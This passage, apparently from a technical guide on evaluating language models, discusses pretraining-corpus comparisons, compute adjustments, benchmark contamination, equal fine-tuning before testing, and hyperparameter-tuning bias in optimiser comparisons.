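| Corpus or model | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Average of 11 | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1.0 | 10.2 | 67 | 52 | 60 |
| DCLM | 1.0 | 10.2 | 64 | 40 | 47 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.0 | 10.2 | 60 | 32 | 23 |
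| FineWeb-Edu | 0.3 | 3.1 | 57 | 26 | 21 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.3 | 3.1 | 56 | 39 | 49 |
| Comma-0.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 50 | 27 | 21 |
| CommonCorpus (English) | 0.3 | 3.1 | 47 | 25 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 | 31.2 | 68 | 53 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0 | 162 | 67 | 61 | 76 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.0 | 112 | 66 | 50 | 60 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 4.0 | 40.8 | 52 | 27 | 19 |

At 1 trillion tokens, switching from FineWeb-Edu to Nemotron-CC-HQ raised the average score by 7 points, while training on FineWeb-Edu for 3.3 times as long raised it by only 3. In the earlier example, model B had three times A's compute and more mathematics in its data. Effects of this size could account for B's whole six-point lead, though they may differ on other benchmarks and for larger models.

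Most of the 7-point average lead comes from two benchmarks. Nemotron-CC-HQ led by 20 points on MMLU and 37 on CommonsenseQA, but by only about 2 on average across the other nine. On CommonsenseQA, the FineWeb-Edu model scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. Nezhurina and colleagues note that Nemotron-CC-HQ contains a lot of instruction-like text, and they think this raises MMLU scores at the 1.7-billion-parameter scale. Part of the lead may therefore come from familiarity with the question format rather than better knowledge.

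These results also depend on the shared procedure. The team tuned it on FineWeb-Edu and C4 and didn't retune it for the other corpora, so it may suit some corpora better than others. The shared tokenizer may also suit some corpora better than others.

### Three traps in comparing published models

Readers often compare models of equal size, but such models can differ greatly in training compute. SmolLM2-1.7B used about 11 times as much compute as the open-sci-ref model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, which has the same size and a slightly higher average across 11 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-1.5B used 16 times as much as the open-sci-ref model for the same average. The extra compute may have brought gains that the average doesn't show, since Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9 points higher on MMLU and the benchmarks largely leave out code and mathematics.

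Scaling trends can also mislead, because a weak small model makes the rest of its family look as if it scales well. EuroLLM-1.7B, for example, scored 5 points below the FineWeb-Edu model trained on 300 billion tokens, despite using 13 times as much compute. The two models differ in many ways, including EuroLLM's multilingual data, so the comparison doesn't show why it scored lower. Suppose a larger model in some family uses ten times the compute of the smallest and scores 70. The extra compute seems to add 18 points if the smallest model scores 52, but only 10 if it scores 60, even though the larger model is the same in both cases.

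The third trap is ranking corpora at a single scale. Eight of the nine corpora kept roughly the same order at all four model sizes. The exception was MixtureVitae, which mixes openly licensed text with a lot of mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction data. It was near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters but came within a point of FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion. It came that close because it led by 13 points on MMLU and 28 on CommonsenseQA. On the other nine benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu averaged 64 and MixtureVitae 59. Small models may learn little from instruction-like text because they can't yet handle the format. That would explain why MixtureVitae ranked higher at the larger size, but the experiment didn't test this.

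### Plotting scores against compute

Plotting each model's score against its estimated training compute, along with a curve of reference models trained with a documented procedure, makes the first two traps easier to spot. On this plot, EuroLLM-1.7B appears well below the curve, and SmolLM2-1.7B appears far to the right of a reference model with the same score. Researchers can also adjust for compute with a regression across many published models.

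The plot adjusts only for the amount of compute, which 6ND only approximates. Two models at the same point on the axis can still differ in data, tokenizer, architecture, tuning and contamination. For example, Hugging Face trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu with 17 percent more compute than the open-sci-ref model trained on the same corpus. The Hugging Face model averaged 54.1 percent and the open-sci-ref model 56.7 percent, so something other than the corpus or the amount of compute caused the gap.

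Models trained with equal compute can differ in how much they cost to run. With the same compute, a developer can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small model on more tokens. The small model may score lower but is cheaper to run, which someone choosing a released model would want to know.

### How far small runs predict the better corpus

Training a full-size model on every candidate corpus would take too much compute, so developers usually train small models and choose the corpus that gives the best results. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora with three random seeds. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which corpus would give the higher average score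 at 1 billion parameters on ten OLMES benchmarks in the cloze format.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80 percent of the time. That is good accuracy for runs that each take around 2 percent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. But 25 corpora make 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices would be wrong. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several small model sizes and extending it to the large size. For the same compute, none was more accurate than ranking the corpora at a single size.

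The compute needed for a good prediction depends heavily on the benchmark. Very small runs were enough for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag needed far more compute, and BoolQ was hard to predict at almost any scale. The choice of measure also affects the predictions. On two coding benchmarks, small models solve so few problems that their accuracy reveals almost nothing about the corpus. Measuring the probability they assign to the correct solution instead raised the share of correct choices to about 80 percent. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

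Random variation limits any such prediction. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation across runs that differed only in their seed was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most tasks. When two corpora's scores are that close, it may be unclear which corpus is better even at full size.

Predictions are less certain when they extrapolate further. The *K2-Horizon* team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on two mixes, one with more web text and one with more instruction data. The instruction-heavy mix averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and the web-heavy mix averaged 36.6. The team then extrapolated trends in prediction loss to a 31-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, and converted the losses into benchmark scores. This forecast favored the web-heavy mix by 57.4 to 55.1, so they chose a version of it for the real models. They may well have been right, but they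 didn't train a large model on the instruction-heavy mix for comparison. The forecast also covers about 340 times as many tokens as the largest run it was based on, and Magnusson and colleagues found no advantage from extrapolating even much less far.

### How contamination raises scores

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it could not work out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

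Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect by inserting questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data. They kept 10,000 other questions out for comparison. A model with 1.6 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter got these results:

| Copies of each question in the training data | Accuracy (percent) |
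| --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 67.6 |
| 12 | 82.3 |
| 144 | 95.4 |

The effect fades if enough clean text follows or surrounds the copies. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points at 40 training tokens per parameter but made no clear difference at 300. Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo 7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. Continuing training for 13 percent of the remaining time removed 87 percent of that gain.

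Many current models train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, so a few copies of benchmark items early in pretraining probably matter little. Copies in mid-training or post-training are more worrying because less training follows them.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether the gain from contamination carries over to reworded questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then had them write out full solutions. Ten copies barely raised scores, but around 100 raised them sharply. The gain disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

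Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got the opposite result with short answers. Singh wrote 2,048 four-option coding tasks, half in SQL and half in Python, where nothing in a task reveals the correct option. For each language, Singh trained two versions of each of two base models, one on the answers to half of that language's tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Having seen the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh changed their structure.

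Schaeffer's and Singh's results may differ because their models had to remember different things. Schaeffer's small models had memorised long passages, which they no longer reproduced when the prompt changed. Singh's models had learned to link a task's identifying key to one short answer, and the reworded tasks still contained the key. Multiple-choice benchmarks may be closer to Singh's case, so a model that does equally well on reworded questions may still be contaminated.

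### How developers and evaluators test for contamination

A developer can search the training data for passages that overlap with benchmark questions. The *K2-Horizon* team looked for shared sequences of eight tokens, scored how closely each document matched, and removed 88,625 documents with close matches to the benchmarks they report. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 85 percent of the matches. The team acknowledges that this search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

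Published filters appear to miss most training examples that closely resemble benchmark questions in meaning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data for such examples, and had a language model judge the closest candidates. They counted a match if learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the benchmark question. Among coding benchmarks, every MBPP problem and 76 percent of CodeForces problems had at least one match. No single published filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the matches. They also found exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic logic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data, a problem the Olmo team has since fixed.

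One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. It's less clear how much these matches raise scores. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote equivalents of questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, and made them 4 in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Models from three families gained 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions, which had no equivalents in the training data. However, the researchers had found no MuSR equivalents in the Olmo data they searched, and the effects on other benchmarks varied. Gains on questions without a match also resemble the effect of training on the test task, which is a separate problem from leaked answers.

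Evaluators without access to the training data can write a new benchmark that closely resembles the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. The new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on it, with Phi and Mistral models among the most affected. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Both tests are too easy for today's best models, but the method works with any benchmark. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues had people solve problems from both sets under time pressure.

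Rewording existing questions takes less work. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared results on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks for 47 public models, from about the time of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Rewording can itself make questions harder. Even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded HellaSwag questions, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted an uncontaminated model's drop from the other models' drops. Their method usually detected models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, but not those trained on the reworded versions.

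The two rankings of the 47 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. This is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for comparing two similar models. The apparent advantage from contamination was 3.5 points or less in 95 percent of cases, and the largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. An advantage of 3.5 points would explain more than half of B's six-point lead over A.

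Other tests look for signs of memorisation in the probabilities a model assigns to benchmark text, but they aren't reliable for finished reasoning models. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most of these tests did about as well as chance when the last training stage included benchmark questions.

### When the training data are secret

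Xiao and Cheng tried to estimate the effect of contamination by comparing models released before a benchmark, which they treated as clean, with models released after it. This confounds contamination with capability, because newer models are also more capable. In one set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as the clean group. With 69 models, the sign of the estimated effect on GSM8K depended on how they averaged the questions.

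It is better to test both models on the original benchmark and on new questions of the same kind, and compare their drops. Suppose that models A and B get these results:

| | Original questions | New questions | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| B | 66 | 59 | 7 |

The new questions may be slightly harder, but that should affect both models about equally. B's drop is 5 points larger than A's, so most of its lead doesn't carry over to new questions. The evaluator needs a lot of questions to be sure of this difference. If one treats the four results as independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly 3 points with 1,200 questions in each set and about 7 points with 198.

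This check can show that B's lead depends on familiar questions, but not whether any remaining lead comes from better data, because a model trained on the same type of question will do well on both sets. If the developers have published token counts, the evaluator can also compare both models with open reference models trained with similar compute. If B is far above the reference curve and A is on it, B's recipe or architecture gets more out of its compute than the reference does, but only further experiments could show whether the recipe or the architecture is responsible.

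## Giving every model the same practice before the test

A model can do well on a benchmark without having seen any of its questions if its developer trained it on thousands of similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that such training explains much of the apparent progress of base models up to mid-2024. They propose giving every model the same practice on similar questions before testing it, since evaluators can't undo the training a model has already had.

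### Practice is not contamination

Training on the test task means using knowledge about an evaluation task when deciding how to train a model. The most direct way is to include instruction data in pretraining, as the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 did. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. A subtler way is to choose the pretraining mix partly by how well small trial models do on benchmarks, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3.

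*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that openly targets benchmarks when selecting pretraining data. It scores a sample of documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples, trains a classifier on those scores, and uses the classifier to select documents from the whole collection.

Contamination, by contrast, is usually an accident, and researchers agree that it shouldn't happen. Training on the test task is often deliberate, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Keeping the test questions secret or writing new ones prevents contamination but doesn't prevent training on the test task.

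The boundary between practicing for a test and training on its questions isn't sharp. A model that trains on reworded test questions may also do better on the benchmark's other questions, which looks more like practice. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain "shallow generalization" if it doesn't extend to related benchmarks.

In coding, practice seems to transfer poorly. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports six experiments that each fine-tuned a model on one kind of coding task. The score on that task rose every time, but scores on other coding tasks didn't improve consistently. The study also tested seven public models that their developers had tuned for SWE-bench. Five had become worse on most of the four benchmarks used, and none had improved on all four.

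### Fifty-six models and one cut-off date

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They included only models with a known number of training tokens, so they could estimate compute with the 6ND formula. They split the models by whether they were trained before or after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention using instruction data and similar practices around then.

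To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K.
- cₑ is the point on the log scale below which models only guess. The "max" stops compute from counting until a model passes that point.
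- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones (it is not the number of parameters here).
- θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute, which is the number of interest.
- ε is random noise.

For example, if logarithms are to base 10 and r is 0.25, α is 0.15, cₑ is 22 and θ is 0.07, an older model trained with 10²³ operations should score 0.25 + 0.15 × (23 − 22) = 0.40. A newer model trained with the same number of operations should score 0.07 more, or 0.47.

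The estimates of θ were about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. Taken at face value, they suggest that developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

The team then fine-tuned all 56 models and tested them again. For MMLU they used the training set that comes with the benchmark, which has about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) drawn from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K they combined two collections of maths problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 examples and 200 million tokens. They trained for three passes over each set. For a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, three passes over the larger set add only 0.03 percent to the token count.

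After the fine-tuning, the newer models' lead disappeared. The estimate of θ on MMLU was −0.5 points, and the difference was not significant on either benchmark. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had been guessing made double-digit improvements. Newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already practiced.

### How the comparison between models changed

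Three model families show the effect. Pythia's developers trained it on a curated collection that probably contained little test-like text, Llama 2's data came mostly from the web, and Qwen 1.5's pretraining included instruction data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 had the best scores for its compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance. After fine-tuning, all three families followed similar trends, and none did better than expected for its compute.

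Models also moved in the rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (at most 21) and 4.8 on MMLU (at most 16).

To measure progress, the team plotted the best accuracy at each level of pretraining compute, once for the older models and once for all models. Giving every model the same fine-tuning shrank the area between the two curves to about a sixth of its original size. The plot leaves out a real improvement in the compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of pretraining compute, but the smaller model takes much less compute to run.

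Fine-tuning also made small models easier to compare. Without it, older models scored at chance on MMLU until their training compute reached about 10²² operations, roughly that of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, they beat chance from about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 410M. A straight-line fit to log compute explained 63 percent of the variation in the older models' scores before the practice and 95 percent after it. Researchers comparing small experimental models could therefore learn more from MMLU by giving the models some practice first.

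These results bear on the comparisons of training data in the previous section. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some corpora may count as high-quality largely because they contain more text that resembles the test. The filter for DCLM, one of the better corpora in those comparisons, used a popular post-training dataset as an example of good text.

### Creating the gap on purpose

The gap's disappearance doesn't prove that practice caused it, so the team tried to recreate the gap using only older models. They copied each older model pretrained with at least 7 × 10²¹ operations and fine-tuned the copy on the task data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The team then fine-tuned the copies again, along with the originals, and the difference vanished.

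They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 65 percent of the time with MMLU scores and 74 percent with GSM8K scores. When the older models had first practised on 64,000 examples, those figures fell to 52 and 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The other check changed the questions instead of the models. Leaderboards at the time usually tested ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze format. The team recast them in MMLU's multiple-choice format, and also did the reverse with MMLU:

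| Benchmark and format | Newer models' lead at equal compute |
| --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, cloze | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Large, similar to MMLU |
| MMLU, multiple choice | About 7 points |
| MMLU, cloze | Not significant |

Newer models did better than older ones on ARC and HellaSwag only when they had to pick a letter, not in the cloze format. This suggests they had learned to handle multiple choice, because memorising the questions should have helped in both formats. Fine-tuning all the models on the MMLU practice set removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions, even though that set wasn't made for ARC or HellaSwag.

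The MMLU result suggests that newer models don't know more than older ones for the same compute. However, the cloze format separates strong and weak models less clearly, so a small difference in knowledge could go unnoticed. In the OLMES tests, for example, Llama 3 70B's lead over Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge was much smaller in that format.

### Other dates, groups and benchmarks

Cut-offs of September 2023 and January 2024 gave similar results, as did splitting the models by training language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning again removed the lead. The two splits overlap a good deal, so this is only partly independent evidence. The team also tested 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Newer ones had a smaller but still substantial lead, which equal fine-tuning also removed.

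Fine-tuning settings could have favoured the older models. The standard learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, lowered the scores of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the team used a smaller rate for these. They also tried five learning rates on every newer model and kept the one that gave the best MMLU score, while leaving the older models' rates unchanged. This moved the newer models' estimated lead only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

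Results on five harder benchmarks were more mixed. Newer models led on all five before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, even though contamination is unlikely on both because MuSR was new and GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the lead shrank by 40 percent and was no longer significant. But it shrank by only 19 percent on MMLU-Pro and 33 percent on the hardest MATH questions, and remained significant on both.

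The practice data may have been a poor match for those two. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead after fine-tuning shrank from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The experiment also can't rule out that the newer models really were better at these harder questions.

### What the causal claim assumes

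In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out the assumptions needed to conclude that practice causes newer models' lead. A model's date can affect its score in three ways: through compute, through practice on the test task, or directly, through everything else developers improved. Nobody can observe how much practice a model had before release. Fine-tuning is meant to bring all models to the same level of practice, so that any lead remaining at equal compute is the direct effect.

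This works only if practice after pretraining has much the same effect as practice during pretraining, which the experiment with the older models supports. The benefit of practice must also reach a ceiling, because otherwise newer models would still be ahead after every model received the same extra amount. The team's evidence for a ceiling is that older models caught up, but this is somewhat circular, because the team also assumes a ceiling when interpreting that result. Their equations also assume that a given amount of practice adds the same number of points to every model, whatever its compute.

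Under these assumptions, practice gave newer models about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The estimated direct effects were −0.4 and 0.0 points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. Rough 95 percent intervals therefore run from about −2 to +1 points on MMLU and from −6 to +6 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is compatible with a real improvement as large as model B's six-point lead over model A in the earlier example.

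### Do benchmarks then agree with each other?

If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

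Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88 percent of model pairs on average, up from 76 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two maths benchmarks agreed only modestly before fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 afterward.

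Fine-tuning could make rankings agree more without making them more accurate, by imposing an order of its own. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured, in bits per byte, how well the models predicted texts from 2025, which none could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78), which suggests that fine-tuning reveals differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

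After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent, and it rose with pretraining compute. This supports using one overall ranking, but it is less helpful for comparing two 7-billion-parameter models with similar compute. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks tend to rank models the same way when their sizes differ greatly. The team also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than 20 percent of the models. Agreement might have been lower with those benchmarks included.

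### Practice without a labelled training set

Many current benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose RL on the benchmark itself:

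1. Take one question with a known answer and train the model on it, rewarding correct answers. This teaches the expected form of the task.
2. Take the benchmark's questions without their answers. For each one, have the model write 32 answers and treat the most common as correct.
3. Reward the answers that match it, update the model and repeat.
4. Test the trained model on the benchmark.

The correlation between model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The choice of the single example changed results on MATH-500 by less than 1 point. In a small timing test on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary evaluation, while fine-tuning on labelled data took 32 times as long.

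The next table shows some individual scores. The clinical benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, requires a diagnosis from a patient's records. The "before" scores for the two Llama models come from the original papers.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | MIMIC-CDM | 21.9 | 42.3 |
| MedGemma 3 4B | MIMIC-CDM | 69.4 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B NuminaQA | MATH-500 | 0.6 | 40.5 |
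| The same Llama model after RL (Oat-Zero) | MATH-500 | 50.0 | 46.3 |

After equal practice, the Llama model with RL saw its lead over its starting model fall from 49 points to 6. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model in the original papers, and most of that lead also disappeared. DeepSeek's distilled version stayed ahead, even though the limit of 3,072 tokens was short for a model that reasons at length. Wang and Heckel conclude that distillation from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself, while many other reported gains mostly reflect familiarity with the task.

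That conclusion needs some caution because published scores for these base models were often too low, as described in the section on post-training, so part of the 27-point gain may not be real. The adjustment is also a form of RL, similar to the training that several of the fine-tuned models had received. If the adjusted base model matches those models, their gain was easy to obtain, but it may still have been a gain in problem-solving.

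The model also practises on the actual test questions, though without their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and scores on the two halves were nearly equal. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already recite many MATH-500 problems before this training. The check can't rule out that RL helps such a model recall memorised answers equally in both halves.

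The first step can be essential. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" for 99.93 percent of the clinical cases, because unanimous answers always win the vote. Voting also doesn't suit code, where correct programs can look different.

### What equal practice may remove

Testing models after fine-tuning measures their potential, meaning how well they do once adapted, rather than how well they work as released. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting scores from both before and after fine-tuning. The first score is useful to someone who wants to use a model unchanged, and the second to someone who plans to fine-tune it on their own data. The public leaderboard LM-Harmony ranks models by their scores after fine-tuning.

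A harder problem is that practice can teach the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For MMLU, the evidence from the two question formats suggests that practice mostly taught models to handle multiple choice. GSM8K is less clear, because a model that has worked through 600,000 maths problems may well have become better at maths, and so may newer models that saw similar problems in pretraining. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead reflected a real difference in ability, even though a modest amount of training could give older models the same ability. Soft-prompt tuning mostly avoids this problem, but only because it equalises little beyond the answer format.

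Equal practice doesn't erase every difference, since models with more compute still scored higher afterwards. We don't know whether it preserves differences due to architecture, because these studies didn't compare models that differed only in architecture.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Incentives* that the method also gives developers less reason to practise for a particular benchmark. They model a leaderboard as a game in which developers give their models extra practice if the gain in rank is worth more than the resources it takes. The first practice examples help most, so a developer can overtake a close rival with little practice. If the evaluator gives every model those examples anyway, further gains take much more practice. They estimate that 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking of Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning,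 and that it would have taken 384,668 after 3,000 steps of equal practice.

The larger number is an extrapolation from fitted curves. The theory also assumes that each model has a single level of ability on the benchmark and that the more able model always scores higher after equal practice, so it can't show that the resulting ranking is right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that equal practice may make it harder to distinguish how well a model generalises from how well it adapts during evaluation.

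The method works only on models that the evaluator can fine-tune, which excludes many commercial ones. It also takes much more computation, since fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 GPU hours, compared with 400 for evaluating them. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed, that benchmark creators should go back to supplying training data, and that providers should make their models easier to fine-tune.

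Finally, the 56 models date from 2021 to mid-2024. Many developers now include instructions and reasoning in mid-training, so two current models may both have had a lot of practice. The 7- and 19-point leads therefore can't be used to estimate how much more practice one has had than the other. Fine-tuning a current reasoning model on short solutions might make it reason less and lower its score. The coding results from 2026 suggest that narrow practice is still a problem, but nobody appears to have repeated the full study with current models.

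### Applying the method to two models

An evaluator with access to both models' weights and suitable data can proceed as follows:

1. Test both models as they are, with the same evaluation harness, and keep these scores.
2. Find practice data that match the task, including details such as the number of options, and remove any test questions. If there are no such data and the answers are short and checkable, consider the RL method.
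3. Set aside some of the data for validation. Fine-tune both models on the same remaining examples, trying the same range of learning rates for each and choosing the best on the validation questions.
4. Record the validation scores during training and continue until both curves flatten. If one model is still improving quickly, the two haven't yet had enough practice for a fair comparison.
5. Test both models again. Repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds if the gap is small.
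6. Compare the remaining gap with what the difference in pretraining compute would predict.

Suppose the same practice raises model A's score from 60 to 70 and model B's from 66 to 72. B's lead has shrunk from 6 points to 2, so unequal practice could explain most of the original lead. B also had three times A's compute. If a tenfold increase in compute raised scores by 15 points, as in the invented regression example, a threefold increase would raise them by about 7. B's remaining lead would then be smaller than its extra compute alone should produce, so it would not support the claim that B's hybrid layers are better.

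## Accounting for optimiser, tuning effort and context length

Equal practice and an adjustment for compute do not account for how well each developer used that compute. Two teams can train the same architecture on the same text and get models of different quality because they used different optimisers or because one team put more work into tuning the settings. They may also have trained on sequences of different lengths, which affects how much compute training takes and what the model can do with a long prompt.

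### What the training settings do

At each training step, the software takes a batch of text and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The simplest optimiser then makes this update:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

If the learning rate is too low, the model learns little from each batch. If it is too high, the loss jumps around or training fails.

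AdamW, the standard optimiser for most of the past decade, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. It also shrinks all parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It replaces the running average M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the update in each direction, with approximately UVᵀ, so that every direction gets the same strength. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, so released models now often differ in their optimiser too.

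The batch size is the amount of text used per step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer steps for the same text. Two trillion tokens make 500,000 steps with batches of 4 million tokens, but 80,000 with batches of 25 million. Developers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and a common rule is to double the rate when the batch size quadruples.

The learning rate also follows a schedule during training. It rises during a short warm-up and later falls, or decays. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the rest of the run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end.

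### How an untuned baseline flatters a new method

Researchers who invent a method usually run it many times and adjust its settings along the way. They may run the baseline only once, with settings copied from an older paper, and then compare that single run with the best of many runs of the new method.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured how much this can matter. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser on two small language models and two small vision models, then calculated the expected result if a researcher could try only a few of them at random. The table shows how much worse the average loss over a run would be than with the best of the 23 settings:

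| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

With the best settings for both, Muon's loss on the language models was 3 to 4 percent lower than AdamW's for the same amount of text. A researcher who tried ten settings for Muon and one for AdamW could report an advantage about three times as large as the real one. These models had at most 34 million parameters, and the percentages depend on which settings were tested.

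The same problem affected comparisons of architectures long before Muon. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-examined the LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s, after newer designs had apparently overtaken it. They used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, weight decay and several other settings for each architecture. Here are perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text (lower is better):

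| Architecture | Published score | After equal tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

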